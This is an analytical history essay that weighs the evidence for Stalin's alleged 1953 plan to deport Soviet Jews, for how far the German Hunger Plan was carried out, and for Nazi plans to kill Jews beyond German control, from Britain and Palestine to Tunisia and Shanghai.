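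Kostyrchenko's first reason is that ten years of access to the archives had produced no document about the preparations. He rules out the possibility that officials destroyed every trace, since the lists alone would have contained hundreds of thousands of names. He also relies on the two surviving drafts of the letter. Shepilov left out the call for merciless punishment, and Kostyrchenko takes this to show that Stalin no longer wanted a public trial. Without a public trial, he argues, there would have been no occasion for the pogroms and the "voluntary" resettlement.

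His remaining reason is political. He thinks Stalin came to see the campaign as a danger to the Soviet state, because an openly racial attack on one people could have broken up a country of many peoples. This inference about Stalin's thinking is much less secure than the finding about the archives.

Naumov, who had helped review Stalin's cases for official rehabilitation commissions, answered Kostyrchenko at a conference in Germany in 1998. He said that officials could have destroyed the papers, as he knew they had in other cases, and that Stalin often gave orders orally. According to Naumov, the deportations from the North Caucasus had begun with oral orders, and officials drew up the documents afterward.

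If Naumov is right about the Caucasus, his reply is strong, because officials would have had no reason to draw up an order afterward for a deportation that Stalin's death had prevented. But an oral order could replace only the written decision. Railway managers, local police and officials in the receiving regions would still have needed instructions, schedules and lists before the first train left, and their copies would have been in many offices. The missing papers are therefore strong evidence against the story of trains and barracks, but only weak evidence against the possibility that Stalin was considering deportation.

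Two of Naumov's discoveries also bear on the question. In 1955 the Czechoslovak Communists asked Moscow for the documents behind the charges against Rudolf Slánský, a party leader executed in 1952. Soviet officials replied that the papers no longer existed, but Naumov and his colleagues later found them in the Central Committee's files. An official denial therefore does not prove that documents are gone. The case against the Jewish Anti-Fascist Committee was so secret that the families of the dead did not know what had happened to their relatives, yet it left nearly 50 volumes of records. The deportation was widely rumored, but no file on it has been found.

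Madievski rates Kostyrchenko's book above all earlier work on the subject, but he gives two reasons for caution about its use of the lack of documents as evidence against a plan. When he wrote, researchers could not see the files of the party's Presidium and Secretariat, where a decision by Stalin would most likely have left a record. Soviet officials had also deliberately removed and destroyed documents, although some trace usually remained.

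Madievski also disputes Kostyrchenko's claim that Stalin was retreating. Kostyrchenko says the militant language disappeared from the central newspapers shortly before Stalin's final illness. But Madievski found an article in Komsomolskaya Pravda of 4 March, the day before Stalin died, that still denounced the "terrorist group" of doctors.

Dymerskaya-Tsigelman takes a middle position, considering a mass deportation unlikely but rejecting the idea that Stalin was winding the campaign down. She thinks he would have held a public trial with death sentences decided in advance, followed by a new wave of terror with many non-Jewish victims. Her view fits the surviving documents best, and it means we can reject the deportation story without concluding that Soviet Jews were safe.

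Later finds have added little to the evidence. In 2004 Kostyrchenko published the January draft together with seven sheets of handwritten names. He reads the names as signatures, while Dymerskaya-Tsigelman and Lyass suspect that they only record who had seen the text. Ehrenburg's name is on the sheets, so the answer matters for his reputation, but it does not help show whether a deportation was planned. Naumov left a private archive that was still in some disorder in 2015. Dumitru knows of no direct evidence so far but still treats deportation as one possible scenario. She points out that the Soviet government long denied the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact and the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn, until the documents came to light.

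### What the deportations of 1944 add

The Soviet state had already deported entire peoples, so we know roughly what it could do. On 23 February 1944, forces under Beria, the police chief, began deporting the Chechens and Ingush from the North Caucasus to Central Asia. Beria reported to Stalin that about 100,000 troops and 19,000 police officers took part, and that they loaded some 478,000 people onto about 180 trains in seven days. He had reason to make the operation look efficient, but nobody doubts that he deported both peoples within weeks.

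In *Przymusowe przesiedlenia narodów w ZSRR*, a Polish survey of these forced resettlements, Ciesielski (1996) argues that some had features of extermination. The authorities knowingly accepted mass death as part of the result, though it was perhaps not their final aim. Tkachenko (2002) records in *История депортации народов России* ("The History of the Deportation of Russia's Peoples") that the Soviet parliament first recognized such deportations as a crime in November 1989.

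Moving 2 million people at the 1944 rate would have taken about 750 trains and about a month of loading. That would have been a huge operation, but in 1953 the country had no front to supply. Finding the deportees would have been harder. The Chechens and Ingush lived mostly in one territory, which troops could surround, while Jews lived in cities across several republics, often in mixed families. The 1959 census counted about 875,000 in Russia and 840,000 in Ukraine. But Soviet internal passports recorded each holder's nationality, so the police could have identified most of them. The state could probably have deported most Soviet Jews if Stalin had insisted, but it would have taken longer than a week.

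The Soviet state could not have kept the deportation secret. Dymerskaya-Tsigelman notes that all of Stalin's earlier deportations took place in complete secrecy and within hours or days. The police would have had to remove the Jews of Moscow and Kiev in full view of foreign diplomats. Stalin valued his reputation abroad as the man who had beaten fascism, and the Doctors' Plot was already damaging it. Albert Einstein sent the Soviet foreign minister a telegram of protest, and on 25 February a US Senate committee backed a resolution against the persecution of Soviet Jews.

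These were reasons for Stalin to hold back, but they had little to do with a shortage of police or trains. So the 1953 case cannot support premise 2, that the plan stopped for lack of means, even if archival evidence later proves that the plan existed. The deportations of 1944 cannot prove premise 1 either. They make the story plausible, since Stalin had treated other peoples this way, but he did not deport the Jews in the nine years that followed.

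### How much weight an undocumented plan can bear

The absence of an order is evidence against a plan only to the extent that the plan would have left records and historians have been able to look for them. A ruler's private intention may leave no records, but preparations involving trains, barracks and lists of names would leave many, both in the capital and in offices far from it. By this test, Stalin probably had no deportation under way in March 1953. Whether he was considering one remains an open question, because the files most likely to answer it were closed when Kostyrchenko and Madievski wrote.

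Testimony should count according to how the witness learned of the plan. A first-hand account by a member of the Presidium would be strong evidence, much stronger than a newspaper's report of what journalists heard from him. Many people repeating one rumor add almost no evidence beyond the first telling, unless some of them saw different parts of the same preparations.

An undocumented plan should not count as another case in an argument about what rulers would do with greater means. Until a document or first-hand account is found, it can be included as an unconfirmed possibility. The alleged German proposal to kill the Jews of Shanghai should be treated with the same caution. The documented deportation of the Chechens and Ingush is far better evidence of what Stalin was willing to do to a whole people.

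## How much of the Hunger Plan was carried out

Unlike the supposed deportation of 1953, the Hunger Plan is documented in papers that officials wrote before the starvation began. Historians agree that senior officials intended something like it, though they dispute how many of them it bound. Germany carried out part of the plan. More than three million Soviet people, most of them prisoners of war, died in German camps or in besieged Leningrad, while the planners had expected tens of millions of deaths.

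To estimate how much of the Hunger Plan was carried out, we can divide the lowest reasonable death toll by the highest target for a low estimate, and the highest reasonable toll by the lowest target for a high one. But these estimates mean little unless the death tolls and targets cover the same people, and here they only partly overlap.

### Backe's arithmetic

Herbert Backe, the state secretary behind the plan, was responsible for food rationing in Germany. He knew a lot about Russian grain, the subject of his dissertation, which he published in 1941 (Gerhard, 2009, *Food and Genocide*). The British blockade had cut off food from overseas, and Germany was living off its reserves. Grain stocks had fallen from 5.5 million tons in 1939 to about 2 million in June 1941, according to *Wehrmacht und Wirtschaftsplanung für das Unternehmen „Barbarossa“* (Lübbers, 2010), a dissertation on German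 economic planning for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

Two days after the invasion began, Backe presented a grain balance for the third year of the war. He expected a German harvest of 24.5 million tons and about a million tons each from France and the Balkans. Deliveries from Poland were running 400,000 tons short, and other occupied territories needed 800,000 tons. To maintain the bread ration, he planned to use 1.3 million tons of reserves and have the army in the Soviet Union eat 1.9 million tons of local grain. Lübbers assumes that Soviet land would later have had to replace the reserves too, for a total of 3.2 million tons. Backe also wanted 1.5 million tons of oilseeds and several million cattle and pigs.

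In guidelines dated 23 May 1941, his agricultural staff had explained where the food would come from. American prosecutors read parts of the guidelines aloud at Nuremberg, and the French history site PHDN (1945) reproduces the transcript. The staff began by noting that Russia's grain surplus depended on how much its own people ate. Russia had exported large amounts of grain before 1914. Its population had since grown by about 30 million, mostly in the cities, and the new city dwellers ate the grain it had once exported.

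The guidelines divided the country into two zones. The black-earth lands of the south and southeast, with the Caucasus, produced more food than they needed, while the northern forest zone, which included Moscow and Leningrad, produced less than it needed. Sealing off the south would free that region's grain for the army and the Reich. The planners expected northern industry to disappear and northern city dwellers to face "most serious distress from famine". They would still feed the oil district beyond the Caucasus mountains because they wanted its oil.

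The guidelines also contain a calculation that weakens their conclusion. If each person ate 220 kilograms of grain a year instead of 250, and horses received a quarter less, Russia would again have nearly as much grain to export as before the First World War. If 170 million people each ate 30 kilograms less, they would save 5.1 million tons. The 3.2 million tons in Backe's balance come to about 19 kilograms per person, less than 8 percent of what people ate.

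In theory, Germany could have taken the grain it wanted by cutting everyone's food slightly. The planners had some reason to doubt that this would work, since war would reduce the harvest and an even cut would require a working ration system. But they also rejected rationing on principle, because it would have given the population a claim on the German administration. Famine on the scale they expected would therefore result from a decision about who should eat, even if the shortage in Germany was real.

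### Where the figure of 30 million comes from

After the state secretaries' meeting of 2 May 1941, the staff of General Thomas, the armed forces' economic expert, recorded the outcome in a one-page note. The English translation that the Nuremberg prosecutors used, in Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), says that "many millions of people will be starved to death" if Germany takes what it needs. The original German phrase, *zig Millionen*, is stronger and means tens of millions. Three weeks later, the guidelines also predicted that "many tens of millions" would become superfluous and would have to die or move to Siberia.

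Neither passage gives a total. The number 30 million comes from the leaders' spoken remarks. Lübbers reports that in mid-June 1941 Himmler told SS commanders at Wewelsburg castle to expect food crises that would reduce the Slavic population by 30 million. The best-known source for this is the postwar testimony of Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general who had a strong motive to blame his dead superior. But Hermann Göring, who was in charge of the economic exploitation of the East, also told the Italian foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, in November 1941 that 20 to 30 million people would starve in Russia that year.

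Historians often connect the figure with the growth in the Soviet population since 1914, which was also about 30 million. The connection is plausible because Backe regarded the new city dwellers as a surplus. The figure also fits the amount of grain the planners proposed to withhold. According to the guidelines, the industrial regions of the north took 5 to 10 million tons a year from the food-producing zone, enough to feed 20 to 40 million people at 250 kilograms a head. The planners may not have reached their number in this way.

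A reasonable estimate of the Hunger Plan's target is therefore 20 to 30 million people. This figure is not comparable to the 31 million in the RSHA's settlement draft, because that draft covered a different territory and a period of 30 years.

### Who died

Soviet prisoners of war died in the largest numbers. Germany captured about 5.7 million soldiers during the war, including more than 3 million in 1941. Christian Streit's *Keine Kameraden* (1978), the standard work on their treatment, puts the deaths at 3.3 million. The lowest serious estimate, by Alfred Streim, is about 2.5 million. About 2 million had died by February 1942. They died of hunger, typhus and cold in camps that were often no more than fenced fields, and on marches to the rear. The SS and the army also shot many of them.

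Historians disagree about how far the army had planned the prisoners' starvation. Streit argued that it had deliberately failed to prepare food for them. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) considers this disproved. By the autumn, at least, senior officers knew they were starving prisoners. On 13 November 1941 Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, told a meeting of staff officers that prisoners in the camps who did not work would have to starve.

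Leningrad comes closest to what the guidelines described. German troops cut the city off by land on 8 September 1941, and later that month Hitler's headquarters decided to refuse any offer of surrender so that Germany would not have to feed the city's people. Soviet authorities counted about 630,000 deaths from hunger, and most later estimates are between 800,000 and 1 million. The great majority died in the first winter, before the Soviets could bring in enough food and evacuate enough people across Lake Ladoga.

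Hunger killed far fewer people in the occupied cities. Timothy Snyder, in *Bloodlands* (2010), estimates that perhaps 50,000 people starved in Kyiv and 20,000 in Kharkiv. Kharkiv's municipal records list about 12,000 deaths from hunger, and some estimates reach 30,000. Kyiv's population fell from about 400,000 when the occupation began to fewer than 300,000 by the middle of 1943. This fall is a poor measure of starvation because it also includes people who fled to the villages and people whom the Germans shot or took to the Reich as laborers.

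Belarus belonged to the forest zone, and Germany occupied all of it. In *Kalkulierte Morde* (1999), Christian Gerlach counts 1.6 to 1.7 million people killed there, including 700,000 prisoners of war, at least half a million Jews and about 345,000 victims of operations against partisans. That leaves roughly 100,000 deaths from all other causes. His count may miss people who died slowly of hunger, but the deaths in Belarus resulted mostly from shooting and imprisonment, not from cutting off the food supply.

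### Working out the share

Snyder estimates that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens, or 14 percent of 30 million, nearly all of them prisoners of war or people in Leningrad. In *Empire of Destruction* (2021), Alex J. Kay, a historian of German occupation policy, puts the total at about 5.3 million, including 3.3 million prisoners and 2 million city dwellers. The highest total, 7.4 million, combines Streit's figure of 3.3 million prisoners with a 1990s Russian Academy of Sciences estimate that 4.1 million civilians died from hunger and disease in the occupied territory.

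| Deaths counted | Number | Share of 30 million | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder, civilians only | 1.1 million | 4% | 6% |
| Kay, civilians only | 2 million | 7% | 10% |
| Snyder, with prisoners | 4.2 million | 14% | 21% |
| Kay, with prisoners | 5.3 million | 18% | 27% |
| Russian Academy, with prisoners | 7.4 million | 25% | 37% |

The last row is the least reliable because the Academy's figure is a rough calculation and includes deaths from disease that might have happened under any wartime occupation. Without that figure, the share is 14 to 27 percent counting prisoners and 4 to 10 percent excluding them. The share depends more on whether we count the prisoners than on which historian's figures we use.

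There are good reasons not to count the prisoners' deaths as part of the Hunger Plan. The guidelines dealt with civilians, especially city dwellers in the north, and the 30 million did not include captured soldiers. Many of the prisoners were peasants from the south whom the planners had meant to keep at work. But the prisoners died because of the same food shortage and the same priorities. In a memorandum that PHDN reproduces, General Nagel of Göring's economic organization ranked fighting troops first for food, then other soldiers, then German civilians, and the occupied population last. The prisoners' deaths are strong evidence that officials were ready to let millions starve to protect German rations, though they are little help in judging how far the plan for the cities was carried out.

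Leningrad raises the opposite difficulty, because its people were among the plan's targets but died outside German control, in a siege that also had military aims. People in Kyiv and Kharkiv starved under German rule, but both cities were in the surplus zone, where the planners meant to keep some industry going. Hunger also killed people in Soviet territory far from the front, partly because Germany held the Ukrainian harvest. The table leaves out these deaths, although cutting off that grain was the plan's central idea.

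We also cannot treat 30 million as an exact number of intended deaths, because the guidelines allowed for people to "emigrate" to Siberia, where some of the tens of millions might have lived. This was hardly a real alternative, since the passage on famine in PHDN's transcript rules out moving them by rail.

### Why most of the target population survived

Germany did not win the campaign. The planners expected the fighting to last a few months at most and to end on a line from Archangel to Astrakhan, about 300 kilometers west of the Urals, but the army never took Moscow or Leningrad and never came near the industrial Urals. So tens of millions of people whom the guidelines would have cut off from food remained on the Soviet side, where their government rationed what it had.

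The planners had also known from the start that they would need troops to control the countryside. The note of 2 May calls for special units to guard the vast areas between the main roads, and suggests using the Reich Labor Service or army reserves. In June, Hitler expected to leave 65 to 75 divisions in the East after victory. Because the Soviet front did not collapse, those divisions went on fighting. Lübbers writes that General Thomas pointed out the lack of force as early as July 1941.

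Friedrich Richter, who handled eastern questions in Göring's organization, came to a similar view. In a letter of May 1943, he wrote that Backe's colonial approach would have been a real possibility if Germany had had the means of force in the occupied territory. This is some of the best evidence for premise 2, because an official who knew the policy from the inside said it had lacked means. But he wrote after Stalingrad, when it was convenient to blame failure on a shortage of men, and he did not say how many men would have been enough.

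People in Kyiv and Kharkiv walked to nearby villages and exchanged clothes and tools for potatoes and flour, and many moved in with relatives there. The guidelines had assumed that surplus and deficit areas lay too far apart for people to trade around a blockade, as people did in France and Belgium, but this was wrong for individual cities. Villages grew their own food in the forest zone too. German and local police set up roadblocks and confiscated food, but could not watch every path. The army kept a ring of troops around only one city, Leningrad.

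Commanders had their own reasons not to try. They wanted quiet roads behind the front and local people to repair railways and bridges, and they feared that a starving population would revolt or join the partisans. According to Lübbers, army supply officers did not live entirely off the land in the first weeks and, when in doubt, relied on deliveries from Germany. Some of the restraint was therefore a choice, and more police would not necessarily have changed it.

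The Germans also depended on peasants to grow the food they took. Hans-Joachim Riecke, Backe's colleague in charge of agriculture in the East, came to believe that peasants would produce more only if they gained something from it. In November 1942 he asked for all resettlement to stop until the end of the war. By June 1943 the occupation authorities were promising peasants ownership of their land. Riecke admitted that this could be seen as a large deception, but he argued that it would work only if the peasants believed it. Other German offices still wanted the land for settlers and kept the promise from being carried out.

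Policy toward the prisoners changed because Germany needed labor. On 31 October 1941 Hitler approved their large-scale use in the German economy, after months of opposing their transfer to the Reich. Göring issued detailed instructions a week later. The decision came too late for most of the men captured that year. In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a senior labor official, complained that only 1.1 million of 3.9 million Russians were still available, and that half a million had died since November. His figures aren't exact, because the army had released some prisoners, but they show that the men kept dying in huge numbers after the state had decided it wanted them alive to work.

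One reason is that the order did not apply equally to everybody. Wagner made his remark about prisoners who did not work two weeks after Hitler's decision. By then officials had begun to feed men who could work, or at least to say that such men should be fed, while weaker men still received rations too small to live on. Backe himself was slow to conclude that Russian workers needed normal rations if they were to work, but Gerhard found in the diary of Backe's wife that he was arguing this by April 1942.

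The campaign's failure also worsened hunger in the territory Germany did hold. Lübbers argues that when supplies from the Reich faltered in autumn 1941, the troops took more and more from the land, and starvation spread in areas under army control. Defeat therefore didn't simply save lives. A quick victory would have spared some of the prisoners and civilians who died that winter, but it would also have freed the divisions Backe needed and put Moscow's food supply in German hands.

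### A binding plan or a set of expectations

Kay made the strongest case for a binding plan in a 2006 article on the meeting of 2 May. He compared the meeting to the Wannsee conference because senior officials at both discussed the deaths of millions as an administrative matter. He concluded that the participants had broadly agreed on mass starvation. He also argued that many state secretaries had probably attended, perhaps along with Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied East, and General Alfred Jodl of the armed forces' high command. Gerlach had already described the starvation policy as a government program, and Tooze also treats it as state policy because the ministries had agreed to it.

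Arnold and Lübbers replied in the same journal a year later, with convincing evidence that Rosenberg and Jodl probably did not attend the state secretaries' meeting. Rosenberg had called off his own meeting with Thomas to see Jodl on the morning of 2 May, and the armed forces' war diary confirms that this discussion took place. Rosenberg met Thomas and Göring's deputy Paul Körner on 3 May. Arnold and Lübbers also show that a second document, which Kay had read as another part of the minutes, looks much more like an agenda that Thomas's staff drew up beforehand.

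Arnold and Lübbers also conclude that the army did not go into the invasion with an approved plan to starve millions of civilians. They read the note as a record of a demand by Backe and see nothing in it to show that the others agreed. Hitler never signed the directive to Göring that Thomas wanted to discuss that day, and no representative of the army high command needed to attend. Thomas was worried about production and wanted to keep factories and farms working.

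In his 2008 response, Kay still argued for a large attendance and rejected their reading of the second document. Lübbers answered him in his dissertation, adding that Göring was in Paris that day and that only Göring or Hitler could have approved something so far-reaching. He also argues that Backe's plan was originally meant for the period after victory. On 2 May Backe wanted the whole armed forces to live off Soviet food in the third year of the war, but the guidelines of 23 May reduced this to two-thirds. Three days later the army's transport chief warned that hardly any economic goods would move by rail before the autumn. Backe then demanded that the troops live off the land from the first day, so in Lübbers's account a shortage of trains turned a long-term plan into an immediate one.

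The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Arnold and Lübbers accept that Backe could have made his demand only on Hitler's instructions, and Kay writes that the planners had no clear idea how to carry out the policy. Lübbers still calls it a Hunger Plan, because the officials had stated their intention before the attack, and he says that his argument does not reduce the army's responsibility for its other crimes. Gibbons (1977), who published a memorandum by the diplomat Otto Bräutigam, also finds that German officials were arguing over the basic principles of the occupation before it started.

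An unsigned order is weak evidence in either direction, since Hitler often gave instructions orally and the guidelines state that the highest authorities had approved the policy. Backe killed himself in prison in 1947, a week after a prosecutor accused him of being the plan's author, but Gerhard rightly says that this can hardly prove that such a plan existed. In the note, Thomas's office recorded tens of millions of expected deaths but no protest. This is stronger evidence because the office had good reason to protect itself on paper, as Lübbers himself points out.

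For premise 1, the dispute mostly affects how widely the intention was shared. The evidence of intent is strong for Hitler, Göring and Backe, who had power over food policy, and much weaker for the army as a whole before the invasion. The dispute also affects how much of the plan counts as carried out. If Gerlach is right that the policy applied from the first day, Germany tried it and achieved perhaps a seventh of its target, counting prisoners' deaths. If Lübbers is right, the Germans never began the plan as Backe had designed it, and most of the dead were victims of decisions officials made under pressure after the campaign had gone wrong.

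## Plans to kill Jews outside German control

Historians dispute whether the Hunger Plan bound the German army in 1941. They agree that Germany had a program to murder the Jews of Europe, but dispute how far it extended. German officials counted Jews in countries that Germany did not rule, and we know more about their intentions toward those people than about their ability to carry them out.

One way to test whether lack of control had prevented the killing is to look at places where German power grew while the aim stayed the same. If officials started killing soon after they gained control of a territory, lack of control had probably been the obstacle. If they held a territory for months without starting, they either lacked something else or had other priorities.

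### The Wannsee list

At the Wannsee meeting of January 1942, Heydrich presented a table of Jewish populations. Yad Vashem's *Reich Secret Document* includes the table in English, as part of the minutes written by Adolf Eichmann, who ran the RSHA's office for Jewish affairs. The table gives a total of over 11 million people, divided into two groups. Group A covers Germany, the territory it had annexed or occupied, and unoccupied France, and its entries add up to 4.5 million. Group B covers the Soviet Union, Britain, neutral states and most of Germany's allies, and its entries add up to 6.8 million, including 5 million in the Soviet Union.

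Seven of the countries were neither under German control nor allied with Germany. The table lists 330,000 Jews in Britain, 55,500 in the European part of Turkey, 18,000 in Switzerland, 8,000 in Sweden, 6,000 in Spain, 4,000 in Ireland and 3,000 in Portugal. Together these Jews made up less than 4 percent of the table's total.

The list is good evidence that the security police regarded Jews in neutral and enemy countries as part of the same task. Heydrich said this to senior officials from the main ministries, and the protocol records no objection. But the list does not show that anyone had worked out how to reach these people. The participants discussed practical steps only for countries where Germany already had influence. For example, they wanted to impose an adviser on the Hungarian government and approach the Italian police chief. The protocol records no steps for Britain, Switzerland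 or Spain, and Heydrich said that the start of each large operation would depend mostly on how the war went.

They also sorted countries by how easily they could act in them, and the neutral states came last. Martin Luther of the Foreign Ministry suggested postponing action in the Nordic states, where he expected trouble and there were few Jews. Josef Bühler asked for the General Government, which he represented, to go first because transport was no great problem there.

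The table also covers only Europe, leaving out Asian Turkey and about 250,000 Jews in the Asian part of the Soviet Union. One possible exception is the figure of 700,000 for unoccupied France, which is much too high for the south of the country. Some historians, including Peter Longerich, think it included French North Africa. *Did the Nazis plan to extend the final solution beyond Europe?* (Cockerill, 2024) argues that the Germans got the number wrong, since they listed nobody in the British, Italian or Spanish colonies. This explanation fits the rest of the table better.

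### Preparations for Britain

Germany had made police preparations for Britain in 1940, before it began the systematic murder of the Jews. The RSHA compiled a Special Wanted List of some 2,800 people to arrest after an invasion. The list included politicians, exiles, writers and prominent Jews, among them Sigmund Freud, who had died in London the year before. Heydrich chose Franz Six, a professor and SS officer, to lead the security police in Britain, with detachments planned for London and several other large cities.

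The SS therefore meant to arrest its enemies in Britain, but the list was far too short to be a plan for the whole Jewish population. Even if every name on it had been Jewish, it would have covered less than 1 percent of the 330,000 Jews in the Wannsee table's entry for Britain. The army had a broader plan to intern able-bodied men aged 17 to 45 and ship them to the Continent, but it applied to British men in general.

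Heydrich appointed Six on 17 September 1940, the day Hitler postponed the invasion indefinitely. By the time the regime was murdering Jews across Europe, it had no realistic prospect of landing in Britain. The staff and the program of murder therefore never existed at the same time, and we have to guess what the staff would have done as part of that program. The guess is not difficult, because in 1941 Six led an advance detachment of one of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile SS units that shot Jews in the Soviet Union.

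### Hitler's promise to the Mufti

On 28 November 1941, Hitler received Haj Amin al-Husseini, the exiled Mufti of Jerusalem and a Palestinian Arab leader. The Mufti wanted Germany to publicly declare its support for Arab independence. Hitler refused because a declaration would alarm the French about their colonies and tie down German troops in the west, but he offered a confidential assurance instead. According to the German record, which Jewish Virtual Library's *The Holocaust* reproduces in English, he said that once his armies had passed the Caucasus, Germany's only objective would be "the destruction of the Jewish element residing in the Arab sphere". He also said Germany would ask one European nation after another to solve its "Jewish problem", and later make a similar appeal to nations outside Europe.

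Fritz Grobba, a German diplomat who was also present, recorded the promise differently. In his version, Hitler spoke of destroying the power that protected the Jews, meaning Britain. The Mufti's memoirs match Grobba's account. The Mufti had an obvious reason to leave out a promise of murder, but Cockerill points out that the Mufti wrote openly about Himmler telling him in 1943 that Germany had killed 3 million Jews.

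The talk is decent evidence of Hitler's attitude but poor evidence of a plan. Even if the more murderous version is accurate, he was putting off a visitor who had asked for something else, and he risked nothing by making a promise about land he had not conquered.

Michman, in *Adolf Hitler, the Decision-Making Process Leading to the “Final Solution of the Jewish Question”*, rejects some writers' stronger claim that the Mufti persuaded Hitler to begin the Holocaust. Heydrich sent the Wannsee invitations the day after the Mufti met Hitler, but they referred to an authorization that Göring had given him in July. Michman thinks the campaign would have reached Jews beyond Europe "if the opportunity presented itself".

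In December 1942, propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels similarly wrote in his diary of exterminating the Jews in Europe and "possibly in the entire world". The killing in Europe was well advanced by then, so "possibly" suggests that plans for Jews elsewhere were still undecided.

### Rauff's unit for Egypt and Palestine

In the summer of 1942, Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army advanced into Egypt, and the SS prepared a unit to follow it. Walther Rauff, its commander, had helped develop the vans in which the SS gassed Jews in the East. Mallmann and Cüppers (2007), in *Elimination of the Jewish National Home in Palestine*, found that the unit was waiting in Athens for orders. They argue that it would have followed Rommel to Palestine and organized the murder of almost 500,000 Jews there, with local Arab collaborators doing much of the killing.

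The unit existed, but its purpose is less certain. According to Wikipedia's *Einsatzgruppe Egypt*, the word "Palestine" never appears in the archival documents. On 20 July 1942 Rauff went to Tobruk to report to Rommel, but Rommel was some 500 kilometers away at El Alamein, so the two probably never met to agree on what the unit would do.

Cockerill also objects that Rauff had 24 men, while the Einsatzgruppen in the Soviet Union had about 3,000, not counting the army and local auxiliaries. He points out that units of the same type had operated in Poland in 1939 and 1940 without trying to kill every Jew. In Rauff's papers, he found plans to use Jews as forced laborers but none of the usual terms for killing, such as "special treatment". He also argues that the SS had mostly given up mass shooting by June 1942. This last point is weak, since German units and local police shot hundreds of thousands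 of Jews in Ukraine and Belarus that year.

The unit's size is not conclusive either, because a few SS specialists could do enormous harm if a local police force worked for them, as they later did in Hungary. But Palestine's police were under British command, and Rauff would have had to replace them with volunteers he had not yet recruited, whose language most of his men did not speak. A German conquest of Palestine would probably have led to mass murder, but Rauff's past and the existence of his unit are not enough to show that an extermination was ready to begin in 1942.

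Rommel's failure to break through at El Alamein stopped Rauff. Some officials still wanted to attack the Jews of Palestine, and Samuel Miner, in an article published by the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, describes German proposals of 1943 and 1944 to bomb Jewish cities there. A summary in Daily Alert (2016) attributes the idea to the Mufti, with support from the RSHA, and reports that Göring turned it down. Göring commanded the air force, so his refusal was enough to stop the plan without a military defeat.

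### Six months in Tunisia

Rauff led the SS police in Tunisia while Germany occupied it from November 1942 to May 1943. His men extorted heavy fines from the Jewish community, threatened Jews with death, murdered some and sent others to camps in Europe. Yad Vashem's *The Jews of North Africa* also describes harsh forced labor camps. But the Germans did not systematically kill the Jews of Tunisia.

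Historians explain this differently. Satloff, in *Jews in Nazi-Occupied Countries*, sees the fines, labor camps, deportations and executions as "a significant start" on murdering North Africa's Jews, which the Germans had no time to finish. Mallmann and Cüppers argue that the SS held back out of regard for the French and Italians. Cockerill thinks the Germans had no extermination policy outside Europe. He cites a German report of January 1943 that lists the same rations for Jewish laborers as for European workers, including 375 grams of bread a day and 300 grams of meat a week. By contrast, the official ration in the ghettos of occupied Poland was about 200 calories a day.

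The rations are evidence that the army was not starving its Jewish workers to death. But they went to men whose labor the army needed near the front, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened to those men later or to their families.

Rudolf Rahn, the senior German diplomat in Tunisia, wrote to Berlin on 1 March 1943 that a policy such as inciting pogroms against the Jews would be impossible at least until German troops had advanced into Algeria. A colleague at the consulate in Tripoli had made a vaguer remark the year before. Cockerill translates it as saying that the Jewish question would "be solved" in western Libya when the time came, but the German sentence he prints means only that someone would in time have to take up the problem. Rahn's letter is much better evidence of murderous intentions, although he may have been giving his own opinion.

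Tunisia therefore counts against the idea that the SS tried to kill every Jew wherever it arrived, but it does not show that the Jews there would have been safe after a German victory. Six months would have been long enough to deport them if the SS had had willing local police and a railway to the camps, as it did in Hungary. But in Tunisia the Allies were closing in, and German transport had to cross the Mediterranean.

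Cockerill also cites evidence from Paris, where Jews were within German reach. In October 1942 Franz Rademacher, who handled Jewish affairs at the Foreign Ministry, asked several supposed experts whether Iranian, Afghan and Georgian Jews were Jews by race. One professor answered that Iranian Jews were distinct from the rest. Walter Groß, head of the Nazi party's racial policy office, saw no reason to treat any of these groups differently, and by June 1943 the ministry was treating Iranian Jews in France like other Jews. As Cockerill says, officials would hardly have held this debate if Hitler had already ordered the murder of all Jews everywhere. But the debate was about who counted as a Jew, and once officials had decided, they did not spare people for coming from outside Europe.

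### The Meisinger claim

According to a story in many books about wartime Shanghai, Josef Meisinger, the Gestapo's representative in Japan, urged the Japanese in the summer of 1942 to kill the city's Jews. Japan controlled Shanghai, and about 20,000 Jewish refugees had gone there, mostly from Germany and Austria. Meisinger supposedly proposed abandoning the Jews on ships at sea, working them to death in mines or using them for medical experiments.

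The story comes from *The Fugu Plan*, a 1979 book by Marvin Tokayer and Mary Swartz. Tokayer had interviewed Mitsugi Shibata, a former Japanese vice-consul who said he had heard the proposals. Shibata's first-hand account is better evidence than a rumor, but he gave it some 30 years later and part of it is wrong. He recalled Meisinger boasting about experiments on Jews at Bergen-Belsen, but in July 1942 Belsen was a prisoner-of-war camp with very few Jews in it. Belsen became notorious only after British troops reached it in 1945, so Shibata had probably mixed later news into his memory.

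Kenji Kanno, a scholar in Tokyo, used Japanese diplomatic archives and testimony from Shibata's widow to reconstruct the episode in *Was there a plan for Jewish extermination in Shanghai under Japanese military rule?* (2018). He has since studied the papers of Toshiro Saneyoshi, the naval captain who handled Jewish affairs in Shanghai from April 1942 to June 1943. Saneyoshi's granddaughter found the papers, which include his diaries and letters to his wife, in metal boxes in the cellar of the family house, as Kanno describes in *Towards Positive Historiography of Japan's Jewish Policies in Wartime Shanghai* (Zinberg and Kanno, 2020).

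Kanno concludes from these papers that Saneyoshi was working on a plan to move the refugees into one district, and that Jewish community leaders were trying to stop this move, not an extermination. The Japanese announced the move in February 1943. The refugees they forced into the district lived in poverty and under guard, but the Japanese did not set out to kill them.

The evidence is incomplete because bombing destroyed many Japanese records and officials burned others before the Allies arrived. Still, the case against the Meisinger plan is stronger than the case against Stalin's supposed deportation. The latter rests mostly on the absence of documents in Moscow, whereas the papers of the officer in charge in Shanghai describe a different plan.

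German officials did spread antisemitic propaganda in Japan and encourage action against the refugees. Fritz Wiedemann, the German consul in Tianjin, testified in 1951 that he had orders to explain German racial policy to the Japanese and suggest measures. Zinberg and Kanno report the testimony of Joseph Schulhof, a refugee in Tianjin, who recalled Japanese officers warning the community that Germany was pressing the Japanese to build gas chambers. The officers then asked for gold and platinum, and told the Jews to forget the threat once they had paid. Schulhof's account shows how officers could use a rumor of extermination to extort valuables.

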